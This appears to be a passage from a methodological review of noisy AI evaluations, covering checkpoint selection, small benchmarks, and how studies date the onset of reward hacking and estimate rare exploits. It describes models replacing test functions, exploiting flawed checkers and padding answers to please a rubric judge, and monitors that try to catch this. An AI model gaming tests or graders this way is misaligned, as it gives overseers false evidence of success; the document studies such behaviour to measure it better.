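| Diffusion Policy | 61.1% | 55.7% | 5.5 points | 5.0 points |
| ACT | 74.0% | 67.9% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0% | 50.3% | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4% | 40.8% | 13.6 | 6.6 |

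Zhang and colleagues point out that the gap reflects both luck and real decline late in training. The clearest decline is on the dishwasher task, where DEAS averaged 97.0% at its peaks and 27.2% over the last five checkpoints, a difference too large to come from luck in 100 episodes. This task accounts for more than half of the average gap for DEAS, and without it all four methods have gaps of 5 to 7 points.

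Luck could explain most of what remains. Twenty equally good checkpoints with independent errors would give average gaps of about 6 to 7 points on those eight tasks. The match doesn't prove that luck explains everything, since real checkpoints differ in skill. They are also tested on the same 100 starting positions, so luck contributes somewhat less to the gaps than it would with independent errors.

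Even the decline on the dishwasher task is hard to interpret. The robot begins every episode in the same state, so the 100 episodes repeat a single situation, and a small change in the robot's behaviour could turn most of them from successes into failures. An average over five checkpoints cannot show whether the policy steadily lost skill or kept switching between working and failing.

The choice of summary also changes which method wins. When the robot moves a single plate, ACT has the higher peak (70.0% against 67.3% for Diffusion Policy), but Diffusion Policy has the higher late average (61.7% against 60.1%). Diffusion Policy's late average has a standard error of 4 points, so neither ranking is reliable. The reversal is much larger on the dishwasher task, where DEAS beats Diffusion Policy by 37 points at the peak and trails it by 24 at the end.

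The average score of late checkpoints describes the training method, but a team can deploy only one checkpoint. If it prefers the highest-scoring one, it can test that checkpoint again on new questions. The new score has no selection bias, because any luck that raised the first score does not carry over.

### An ability that rests on one or two answers

Selection and small samples can also create the appearance of a new ability. An earlier checkpoint of the search agent scored 0% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, which require the agent to combine several facts. Verma writes that v5 later "broke through to 6.7%" as it learned to make 2.5 searches per question, and describes the ability as "emerging, not solved".

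The 6.7% figure fits 1 correct answer out of 15 or 2 out of 30, but no whole number out of 36, so the breakthrough is probably one or two correct answers. Verma does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the percentages and the approximate size of the sets.

With 2 correct answers out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 22%. With none correct, it runs from 0% to about 12%. The intervals overlap so much that the agent may not have changed at all. If its true rate had stayed at 4.9%, the published score of the 3-billion-weight agent on MuSiQue, it would get 0 of 30 questions right 22% of the time and at least 2 right 44% of the time.

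The correction in Verma's book gives 500-question scores for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but not for MuSiQue, so the MuSiQue claim still rests on the small evaluation. On 500 questions, a true rate of 6.7% would produce about 33 correct answers, with a typical error of 1.1 points, and would be easy to tell from zero. Until someone makes that measurement, the MuSiQue breakthrough may be an artifact, though this is much less well documented than the inflation of the TriviaQA score.

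The average number of searches is better evidence that something changed, because every question contributes to it, whether or not the answer is correct. Thirty questions can therefore reveal a shift in search behaviour much more easily than a change in a success rate near zero. The agent may well have begun to search more persistently at that point, but showing that this made it better at multi-hop questions would require more questions.

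### What more questions cannot settle

Verma scored v5 twice on 500 questions per set. Overall accuracy was 30.8% in the first evaluation, in April, and 23.1% in the later one.

| Question set | April evaluation | Later evaluation | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.6% | 44.0% | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions | 35.0% | 21.4% | 4.8 |

Sampling error alone would almost never cause differences this large. Verma lists other possible causes, including different question files, a changed description of the search tool, different rules for extracting answers, and a different state of the search index. The two evaluations may also have loaded different checkpoint files. Verma therefore considers v5's first place supported but its absolute accuracy unresolved.

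The two large TriviaQA evaluations differ by 11.6 points, slightly more than the 11.1-point fall from the small evaluation to the April one. Chance and selection can easily explain the fall from 66.7% to 55.6%. But if the true accuracy is 44.0%, the other large evaluation's score, a single 36-question evaluation would score 66.7% or more only about 0.5% of the time. Some of the fall could therefore come from changed settings, so a team needs to freeze the grader and settings along with the questions.

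Even without such problems, a 500-question evaluation is less able to distinguish checkpoints than Verma suggests. The book gives a margin of ±4.4 points for a 500-question score and concludes that this is enough to detect a 5-point difference between checkpoints, but that margin applies to a single score. The margin for the difference between two scores near 50% is ±6.2 points if the checkpoints answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, with difficulty spread evenly and unchanged between checkpoints, it is still about ±5.1 points.

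Tests of mathematical reasoning have the same weaknesses in a more extreme form, because some of the best-known ones contain only 30 problems. On one of these, AIME 2024, which comes from an American mathematics competition, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several published reasoning models under the same conditions. Among models with 1.5 billion weights, the improvements over the base model on AIME 2024 were within the base model's own variation across repeated runs. Running the same model on five computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points in one case and 6 in another.

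Verma had to retract a claim that one version of a model was better than another. The first version had scored 6.7 points higher on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems. When each version was evaluated four times, the first scored 2.5 points lower, and the difference was not significant. The repeated evaluations still covered only the same 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly lower on the newer AIME 2025, which suggests that some of their gains were specific to the older problems.

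### How many training runs a small gain needs

A precise score for one checkpoint still describes only one training run. To compare two training recipes, Verma calculates the number of runs needed with a standard formula:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs per recipe, Δ is the gain to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs with different seeds. The constants z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Verma uses a σ of 5 points.

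| Gain to detect | Runs per recipe | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Few teams can do 198 runs, so a 2-point gain from one or two seeds is weak evidence, no matter how many questions the team used.

The size of the evaluation still matters because its noise adds to σ. Suppose the 5 points came entirely from differences between the trained models. If the team scored every model once on the same 36 questions, randomness in the answers would add noise of about 6.8 points, and detecting a 5-point gain on those questions would take about 45 runs instead of 16. With 500 questions, it would take 18 runs.

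Verma warns that σ must come from separate training runs, but some of the book's figures appear to come from repeated evaluations. One example puts the requirement at about 7 runs for a model with 4-bit weights and 56 for one with 16-bit weights. That ratio matches the standard deviations an appendix gives for the two models on AIME 2024, 2.9 and 8.5 points over four seeds. The appendix also gives a four-seed standard deviation of 4.1 points for the base model, which had no further training, so its seeds can only have varied its answers. With just four scores per model, a ratio this large would also arise by chance about one time in nine.

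### Why 50 items were enough for *CHART*

*CHART*'s small check worked because the decision it had to support was much easier, not because it used more items than Verma's. Going from 36 to 50 items reduces the typical error by only 15%.

The method trains a search agent to send several searches at once, using a few harnesses at a time. Every 20 steps, the experimenters measure the share of turns with more than one search and retire any active harness that reaches 85%.

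Whether the small check gives the right result depends on how far the true rate is from 85%. In the table, each question counts as one independent observation, and a harness needs at least 43 out of 50 to pass.

| True rate of parallel search | Chance that the 50-item check retires the harness |
|---|---|
| 60% | less than 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

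The procedure keeps most decisions away from the middle rows. New harnesses enter training with rates as close as possible to 60%. The experimenters check only every 20 steps, so a harness that passes the threshold has usually reached 95% to 100% by the next check. They also set the threshold at 85%, although they consider the behaviour learned at 80%, partly to allow for noise. The one harness on which the 150-question evaluation disagreed was in the risky range.

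Agreement on 32 of 33 harnesses was nevertheless easy to achieve. The larger evaluation took place around steps 60 and 80. The training run had retired only 2 harnesses by step 60 and 4 by step 100, so many of the 33 were probably well below the threshold, where almost any check would have given the right answer. The two checkpoints also come from the same run, and the same harness is the exception at both, so the 66 decisions are not independent.

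The experimenters also used the 50-question evaluation to choose a checkpoint, the task on which Verma was misled. They averaged each checkpoint's accuracy over all 33 harnesses, so each score was based on 1,650 rollouts. The comparison with 150 questions tested only the decisions to retire harnesses, so it provides no direct evidence about the choice of checkpoint.

Mistakes also did little harm, because a harness retired too early is replaced by another that the agent can still learn from. By contrast, Verma's small evaluation had to distinguish between checkpoints that differed by less than its error, and a lucky score was used directly in comparisons with other agents.

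However, retiring a harness early is harmless only if it happens rarely. In another run, the experimenters also tracked the agent's behaviour during training and retired each harness as soon as the running estimate crossed the threshold. This run retired 4 harnesses in 200 steps instead of 12. On harnesses it had never seen, the agent searched in parallel on 7% of turns, compared with 89% in the standard run, and its accuracy was 37% instead of 51%. The extra training after a harness crossed the threshold had been useful. An evaluation that systematically scored too high could also remove that training, even if each mistake looked harmless.

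## Dating the start of reward hacking

Verma and *CHART* scored checkpoints on separate test questions. Studies of reward hacking often draw the learning curve from training rollouts instead, because the training software already generates and scores them. The experimenters must then decide which rollouts count as hacks and how many hacks mark the onset of hacking. Three groups that published in 2026 made different choices.

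### Three definitions of onset

Deng and colleagues use a threshold of half of all rollouts. In 305 of their 325 runs, the model could replace `run_tests()` with a test function of its own. They count a rollout as a hack if wrong code passes the model's own tests. They also count it if the model wrote a test function that would let wrong code through, even if the attempt failed or the code was correct.

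*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies the same loophole but defines a hack more narrowly, as wrong code that passes the model's own tests. A run counts as hacking once such rollouts outnumber correct answers. It also counts as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half the original model's rate, or about 6%. This second rule covers models that collapse into degenerate outputs, such as blank or garbled text, which would otherwise look like models that had resisted hacking. Only 12 of 670 runs collapsed.

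Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created the flaw themselves so that they could observe the model discovering it. In their environment, CHERRL, a language model acts as a judge and scores open-ended answers against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself. Two signals must pass their thresholds together before the experimenters declare an onset:

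- the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus
- the share of high-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature, according to a text-matching program.

They average each signal over five steps and date the onset with each of 12 pairs of thresholds. The most common date becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest dates form an interval around it.

These definitions place the onset at different heights on the curve.

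| | What the experimenters compare | Share of outputs hacking at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Hacks with all rollouts | 50% |
| Wong and colleagues | Successful hacks with correct answers | About 26% if the model otherwise solves 35% of problems |
| Wang and colleagues | Two smoothed signals with 12 pairs of thresholds | At least 16% to 24%, depending on the gap threshold |

The 26% in the second row assumes that hacks replace the same fraction of correct answers as of incorrect ones. If the model solves a share c of the problems when it does not hack, successful hacks outnumber correct answers once the hack rate exceeds c/(1 + c). Wong and colleagues report a solve rate of about 35% when hacking begins, which gives a threshold of about 26%. On easier problems c is larger, so the model has to hack more often before the run counts as hacking.

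The definition matters little when hacking spreads quickly. In one CHERRL run, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so any threshold in that range gives nearly the same date. In another run, the share took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

### How the thresholds move the date

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They did one run on each dataset with each of four biases, which gave the model a bonus for using particular words (lexical bias), closing politely or reassuringly (tone), praising its own answer (self-praise) or using a three-part structure (format). The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

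| Dataset and bias | Reference onset | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The reference onset is at or near the early end of every range. For format bias, it is the earliest of the 12 dates, and with other reasonable thresholds, the onset is up to 142 steps later. A single onset date is misleading for this behaviour because it spread gradually.

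Requiring both signals also made a large difference to the onset date in that run. The share of answers with the three-part structure had already reached 20% by step 171, enough for some of the threshold pairs, but the reward gap was still too small, so the date stayed at step 301. A team that tracked only the structure could have reported an onset 130 steps earlier.

The second signal may overstate how common a shortcut is because it covers only answers with a total score of at least 0.99. An answer that earns the bonus needs 0.49 from the ordinary judge to enter this group, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The group therefore contains a higher proportion of hacks than the model's output as a whole. The reward gap does not have this problem, since it is 0.5 times the share of all answers that earn the bonus.

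A fixed gap threshold can also make reward hacking appear to start earlier when the bonus is larger. With format bias, the reference onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262 as the experimenters raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0. But the share of answers with the rewarded structure reached the same levels at nearly the same steps for all three bonuses, 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. If the experimenters kept the same gap thresholds, the earlier onset may be mostly arithmetic, because a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. With lexical bias on HealthBench, a larger bonus did speed up the behaviour itself, with the share of answers showing it reaching 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80 as the bonus rose.

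To check whether people could see the shortcuts, five of the paper's authors rated 120 answers from four of the runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the reference onset. Each author rated how strongly the shortcut appeared, from 0 to 2, without knowing the training step, the reward or the others' ratings. All five gave the same rating to 85 answers, and their overall agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that people can recognise the shortcuts consistently. But Wang and colleagues don't report how the ratings changed around the onset, so the audit does not confirm the dates.

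### How much repeated runs differ

The ranges above show how the date changes with the thresholds in a single run. To estimate how much it changes from run to run, experimenters have to repeat the same recipe. Deng and colleagues did this with 325 runs across 33 recipes. Each recipe is a combination of a starting model, an order of problems, a learning rate and a number of rollouts per problem. They wanted to use SimHack, a simulator that learns from smaller runs how hacking on one problem spreads to others, to predict the onset without running the full training.

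For comparison, they also tested how well real runs predict other real runs. They took eight recipes with ten runs each, randomly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. Over 100 splits, the average error was 23.5%. One recipe had no error. Among the others, the error ranged from 9% for the recipe that started with the easiest problems to 45% for the one that left the most hackable problems until last. Five runs per recipe were also too few to rank the recipes reliably, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and observed rankings.

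The spread between single runs must be even larger, because taking the median of five runs removes some of the variation. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average error of 23.5% implies a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the typical onset. A recipe with a typical onset at step 100 would then produce onsets between steps 60 and 140 in about two thirds of its runs.

SimHack's predictions had an average error of only 11.3%. The simulator had an advantage over predictions from five real runs because its median came from 100 simulated runs per recipe and so contained little noise. The median of five real runs is as noisy as the median it is used to predict. Under the same bell-curve assumption, even someone who knew the true median would miss the median of five new runs by about 17%, so SimHack's result probably includes some luck.

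The sample-size formula from the previous section gives the number of runs needed to compare two recipes. This table assumes a typical onset at step 100 and a standard deviation of 40 steps.

| Difference in average onset | Runs needed per recipe |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | about 10 |
| 20 steps | about 63 |
| 10 steps | about 250 |
| 5 steps | about 1,000 |

Onsets in other environments may vary less. In CHERRL, the three format runs, which used different bonuses, reached each prevalence threshold within 9 steps of one another. But Wang and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they have no direct estimate of the spread between repeated runs.

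### Runs that never cross the threshold

When a run never reaches 50% hacking, Deng and colleagues record its last training step as the onset. This keeps the run in the data, but the recorded onset depends on when the experimenters stopped training. For example, if six of ten runs reach 50% at steps 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the other four never do, the onset for those four is recorded as their last training step.

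| Length of training | Mean onset, using the last step | Median onset, using the last step | Mean of the six runs that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 143 | 125 | 105 |
| 400 steps | 223 | 125 | 105 |
| 800 steps | 383 | 125 | 105 |

The mean more than doubles between the first and last rows, although the model behaves identically. Leaving out the four runs that never hacked gives a stable average but hides the most reassuring result, that 40% of the runs never hacked. The median is a better choice as long as more than half of the runs cross the threshold. If fewer than half do, the median is also just the last training step.

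This convention can also make a recipe look perfectly predictable. If none of its runs cross the threshold, they all have the same recorded onset. That is probably why one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate than the rest, shows an error of exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs. Excluding this recipe raises the average error of the real runs from 23.5% to 26.9%.

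Clinical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. They report the share of patients still free of relapse at each point in time, and a team could likewise report the share of runs that have not yet hacked. Wong and colleagues do something close to this by reporting the share of runs that hack as one of their main results. In CHERRL's tests of the bonus size, Wang and colleagues give the end of a range as "360+" when some threshold pairs had not been met by step 360, which avoids presenting the last observed step as the onset.

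### Sixteen prompts behind each point

Each point on a curve based on training rollouts summarises hundreds of rollouts but only a few problems, so the curve is less well supported than it looks. All three papers use GRPO, a training method that compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt, so each batch contains many attempts at each problem. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both use 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 256 rollouts.

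If the correlation between attempts at the same problem is 0.5, the design effect described earlier is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 256 rollouts are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% hack rate is then 9.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. Neither paper reports this correlation, so the table also shows results for a lower correlation.

| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Total rollouts | Equivalent independent rollouts, correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
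|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 8 | 128 | 53 | 28 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 64 | 30 |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 75 | 32 |
| 8 × 16 | 128 | 32 | 15 |
| 2 × 8 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Quadrupling the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 adds almost no information, while halving the number of prompts halves it. The last row shows the batch size in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which trained a model for 20 rounds with two prompts per round. A single round of that size would be nearly useless for dating the onset of hacking, but the experimenters evaluated the final checkpoints separately. Hacks rose from about 39% to 97% of all answers and increased in all five seeds, so the conclusion that hacking grew does not depend on the tiny batches.

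The training software draws 16 new prompts at every step, so the curve behaves like one measured on a subset that is redrawn each time. The model takes 62 steps to see all 992 training problems once. Sampling error at one step mostly does not carry over to the next, so averaging five steps, which covers 80 problems, reduces the standard error from 9.1 to about 4.1 points.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first crossing, without smoothing, so noise tends to make the recorded onset too early. How early depends on how quickly the true rate rises. If it rises by 2 points per step and the standard error is 9.1 points, the first measured crossing of 50% comes about 3 steps early on average, with a standard deviation of 3 steps. Both figures are small compared with a spread of 40 steps between runs. When the onset is sudden, adding training runs therefore helps far more than adding prompts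 per step.

Gradual changes are much harder to date this way. Between 20% and 30%, the format shortcut's rate rose by one percentage point every 14 steps. At that pace, with 30 effective observations per step, an unsmoothed curve would typically cross a 25% threshold more than 100 steps too early. Smoothing is therefore essential, although researchers would still have to choose a threshold even for a curve without noise.

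Noise can also trigger Wong and colleagues' rule for degenerate outputs if a team applies it to single batches. A 6% cutoff implies that the original model answers about 12% of problems correctly. With 30 effective observations, a model that still has that accuracy would score below 6% in roughly one batch in nine. Wong and colleagues plot averages over ten steps, which makes false alarms much less likely.

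When experimenters control the order of the problems, the batches are no longer random samples of the training set. If the most hackable problems come last, the hacking rate measured on early batches will be lower than the rate on the full training set, even if the order has no effect on the model. Testing saved checkpoints on the same mixed set of problems would separate changes in the model from differences between batches.

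### Which dates hold up

The finding that hacking can take over a run is secure. In an earlier version of the overwrite-tests experiment, the original model hacked or tried to hack in about 0.1% of rollouts. It found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps the trained models hacked in about 79% of their answers to test problems. With 30 effective observations, the standard error of a 79% rate is about 7 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the rise. The step at which hacking starts is much less certain, because a new run of the same recipe could easily cross the threshold at step 60 or step 140.

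Wong and colleagues found that easier training problems delayed hacking by an average of 70 steps. Part of this delay could come from defining the start of hacking as the point where hacks outnumber correct answers, since a model that solves more problems must hack more often to reach that point. The model initially solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set, so the required hack rate is about 17% on the hard set and 33% on the easy set. At a rise of 2 percentage points per step, this difference accounts for only about 8 of the 70 steps. The remaining delay is larger than chance would normally produce with ten seeds per setting.

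Wong and colleagues also found that only 60% of runs without a monitor hacked on the easy set, compared with 100% on the hard set. Some of the remaining 40% might have needed more time, so they extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates on the test problems barely changed. This makes it much more likely that the easier problems prevented hacking in some runs rather than delaying it.

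By contrast, they found no significant delay when they gave the model partial credit for passing some of the tests. Hacking started slightly later in those runs, but ten seeds are too few to distinguish a slight delay from ordinary variation.

Deng and colleagues found an even larger effect from problem order. They used SimHack to choose four promising orders, then tested them in real training runs. On average, reward hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. They chose the orders before seeing any real results, so the gain does not come from picking the luckiest runs. If each order had about ten runs, an effect this large is well outside the usual variation. The changing mix of problems may have inflated the effect somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling, particularly if hacking eventually spreads to most problems. Nobody has measured how much it contributes.

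The six CHERRL onsets fall in the same order under every pair of thresholds, because none of their ranges overlap. But if onsets there vary as much between repeated runs as in the coding runs, a second run could easily reverse steps 68 and 91, or 460 and 478. Wang and colleagues use the order to argue that a model discovers a shortcut sooner when the shortcut often appears in answers that also do the task well. The three biases with the weakest link to good answers all have onsets after step 300, and the other three have onsets before step 162. If the link had no effect, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. The broad pattern is plausible, but it rests on six runs and leaves out the two in which hacking never appeared.

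A difference of a few steps is not enough to rank methods of detecting when reward hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates this date from samples of the model's answers. The agent examines the same run that supplied the reference date, so variation between training runs does not affect the test, but uncertainty about the reference date does. Two versions of the agent, based on different language models, missed the six reference dates by totals of 120 and 167 steps. However, 82 and 84 of those steps came from the format run, where both estimates fell inside the reference range. Counting only the distance outside the ranges, the totals are 11 and 20 steps, and repeated evaluations of the better version on the same run varied by about 8 steps.

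A simpler monitor checked 16 evenly spaced training steps, using three answers from each. It failed to find hacking in three of the six runs. When the experimenters repeated its evaluations on the same run, its estimates of when hacking began had a standard deviation of about 164 steps. The small sample probably contributed to these problems, but the monitor also judged each step in isolation, while the agent could compare steps and look more closely where the behaviour seemed to change.

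Many published dates for the onset of reward hacking rest on few prompts and runs, so some are probably wrong. However, no safety paper published by early December 2026 appears to have corrected its onset date after rescoring its checkpoints. Wong and colleagues extended training to 800 steps to test whether hacking would appear later, and Wang and colleagues reanalysed the same rollouts with 12 pairs of thresholds. Neither group measured the original checkpoints again with more problems.

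## Exploits too rare for a small sample to show

In the earlier version of the overwrite-tests experiment, the original model already hacked or tried to hack in about 0.1% of rollouts. A test of 32 rollouts would have found no hacks 97% of the time, so the learning curve would probably have started at zero. The research group EleutherAI sampled a model's checkpoints much more heavily in a 2026 study of early indicators of reward hacking, so we can use its results to see how far missed hacks can move an onset date.

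### Exploit rates from 0.03% to 61%

The researchers wanted to detect reward hacking early in reinforcement learning, but they produced it by supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits. In their earlier reinforcement learning experiments, described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. GPT-OSS-20b never had to discover a loophole for itself, so the speed at which its exploit rate rose is a poor guide to how quickly exploits would increase in reinforcement learning.

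The coding problems came from the djinn library, which contains 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker, a hint that reveals the flaw, and a secure checker. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one. For example, one flawed checker skips every test if the code contains a certain comment. The main analysis covers eight types. The researchers describe these as separate from the types used in training, although in one passage they identify the test problems as the training set. The calculations below hold either way.

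The researchers sampled 64 completions per problem at each of the first five checkpoints and 3 per problem at each of the last three, where exploits were common. The checkpoint numbers correspond roughly to training steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured rates, assuming that a team attempts a different, randomly chosen problem each time.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Chance that 32 attempts include an exploit | Chance that 100 attempts do |
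|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 1% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 9% | 26% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 13% | 36% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 30% | 67% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 76 | 35% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 44% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 228 | 61% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At checkpoint 1, there were two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, a rate of 0.02%, which is slightly below the published 0.029%. With only two exploits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%. The two exploits were of different types, and four of the other types did not appear before checkpoint 25.

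### How the onset moves with the number of attempts

Suppose a team dates the onset of exploits to the first checkpoint where it sees one. With about 10,000 attempts per checkpoint, it would see an exploit at checkpoint 1 roughly nine times in ten, but with fewer attempts, the date depends heavily on luck.

| First checkpoint with an exploit | 32 attempts per checkpoint | 100 attempts per checkpoint |
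|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |
| 15 | 12% | 26% |
| 25 | 23% | 31% |
| 44 | 49% | 15% |
| 76 | 6% | under 0.1% |

For the same model, the median date is checkpoint 44 with 32 attempts, checkpoint 15 with 100, and checkpoint 1 with 10,000. A fixed subset could do worse than the table suggests, because it might contain no problems of the types that appear first.

A threshold well above zero gives a much more reliable estimate of onset. If the team defines onset as an exploit rate above 10%, it occurs at checkpoint 76 according to the measured rates. With 32 attempts, the team would identify checkpoint 76 about 84% of the time and checkpoint 44 the other 16%. With 100 attempts, it would identify checkpoint 76 about 93% of the time. So a few dozen attempts can show when exploits became common in this run, but they provide almost no information about when exploits began.

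The early, rare exploits would matter more in reinforcement learning, because training rewards any exploit the model produces. With 256 rollouts per step, as in the runs of Deng and colleagues, a model with an exploit rate of 0.029% would produce one about every 13 steps. A 32-attempt evaluation would miss the behaviour 99% of the time, even though training would already be reinforcing it.

The earliest exploits may not be the behaviour that a safety team wants to date. EleutherAI searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning lacked such words in 62.5% of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 and in 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. The researchers say the early exploits look accidental and the later ones look deliberate. A word search can miss a plan phrased in other terms. If the researchers are right, though, deliberate hacking began after the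 first observed exploit, and sampling more attempts would not date it without a way to distinguish deliberate exploits from accidental ones.

### What zero hacks can rule out

A team that sees no hacks can still calculate how common hacking might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no hacks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

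upper 95% bound = 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and stated it for samples larger than 30.

| Attempts with no hacks | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
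| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A flat line at zero on a 32-attempt curve is therefore compatible with a model that hacks in one rollout out of 11.

For the four late exploit types, EleutherAI had 62 problems with 64 attempts each, or 3,968 attempts per checkpoint. Finding no exploits puts an upper bound of 0.08% on the average exploit rate across those 62 problems. The bound holds even if some problems are much easier to exploit than others, because uneven rates make zero exploits less likely for the same average. It does not apply to other problems of the same types. If each problem were exploited either on every attempt or never, 64 attempts at a problem would reveal no more than a single attempt, and the bound for new problems would be 3/62, or about 5%.

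At checkpoint 25, the measured rate for these types was 0.099%, or about four exploits. This is weak evidence that these exploits began between checkpoints 15 and 25, because if the rate had been the same at both, all four would have fallen at the later one by chance one time in 16. The rise to 4.0% at checkpoint 44 is clear.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every hack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. If a grader misses half of all hacks, the bound doubles to 6/n.

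If a behaviour never appears in a sample, it may be absent or just too rare to have shown up. Absence is rarely provable, because a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives almost any text some probability. A team can instead show that the rate is below a level that matters, which depends on how often people will use the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

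Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give harmful answers that a small sample would miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples per request, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until that number reached about 1,000.

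With so many samples, however, grading errors can make rare events appear as well as hide them. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer among their 10,000 samples. The increases Angell and colleagues found may be mostly real, but a team looking for very rare behaviour needs to read the flagged outputs.

### Seeing below the limit with importance sampling

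Direct sampling becomes impractical as the rate falls. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples. Importance sampling tries to avoid this cost by drawing outputs from a different source, the proposal, in which the rare behaviour is common. It then reduces the weight of each output according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

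estimated rate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of samples, and Eᵢ is 1 if sample yᵢ contains the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The original model produces yᵢ with probability p(yᵢ), and the proposal produces it with probability q(yᵢ). If the original model is a thousand times less likely than the proposal to produce a particular hack, that hack has a weight of 1/1000.

EleutherAI applied the weights to the opening words of the model's reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits with no reasoning attached. When they let the donor reason, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, usually with reasoning that led up to them. They gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, let it continue, and checked whether it produced an exploit. They call this method reasoning interpolation. At checkpoint 1, a typical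 five-word opening from the donor had a probability of about one in 7 million under the model, compared with one in 3 trillion for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings also led to exploits more often, in 4.1% of attempts compared with 0.5%.

The resulting estimates were nevertheless far too low early in training.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Directly measured rate | Error |
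|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

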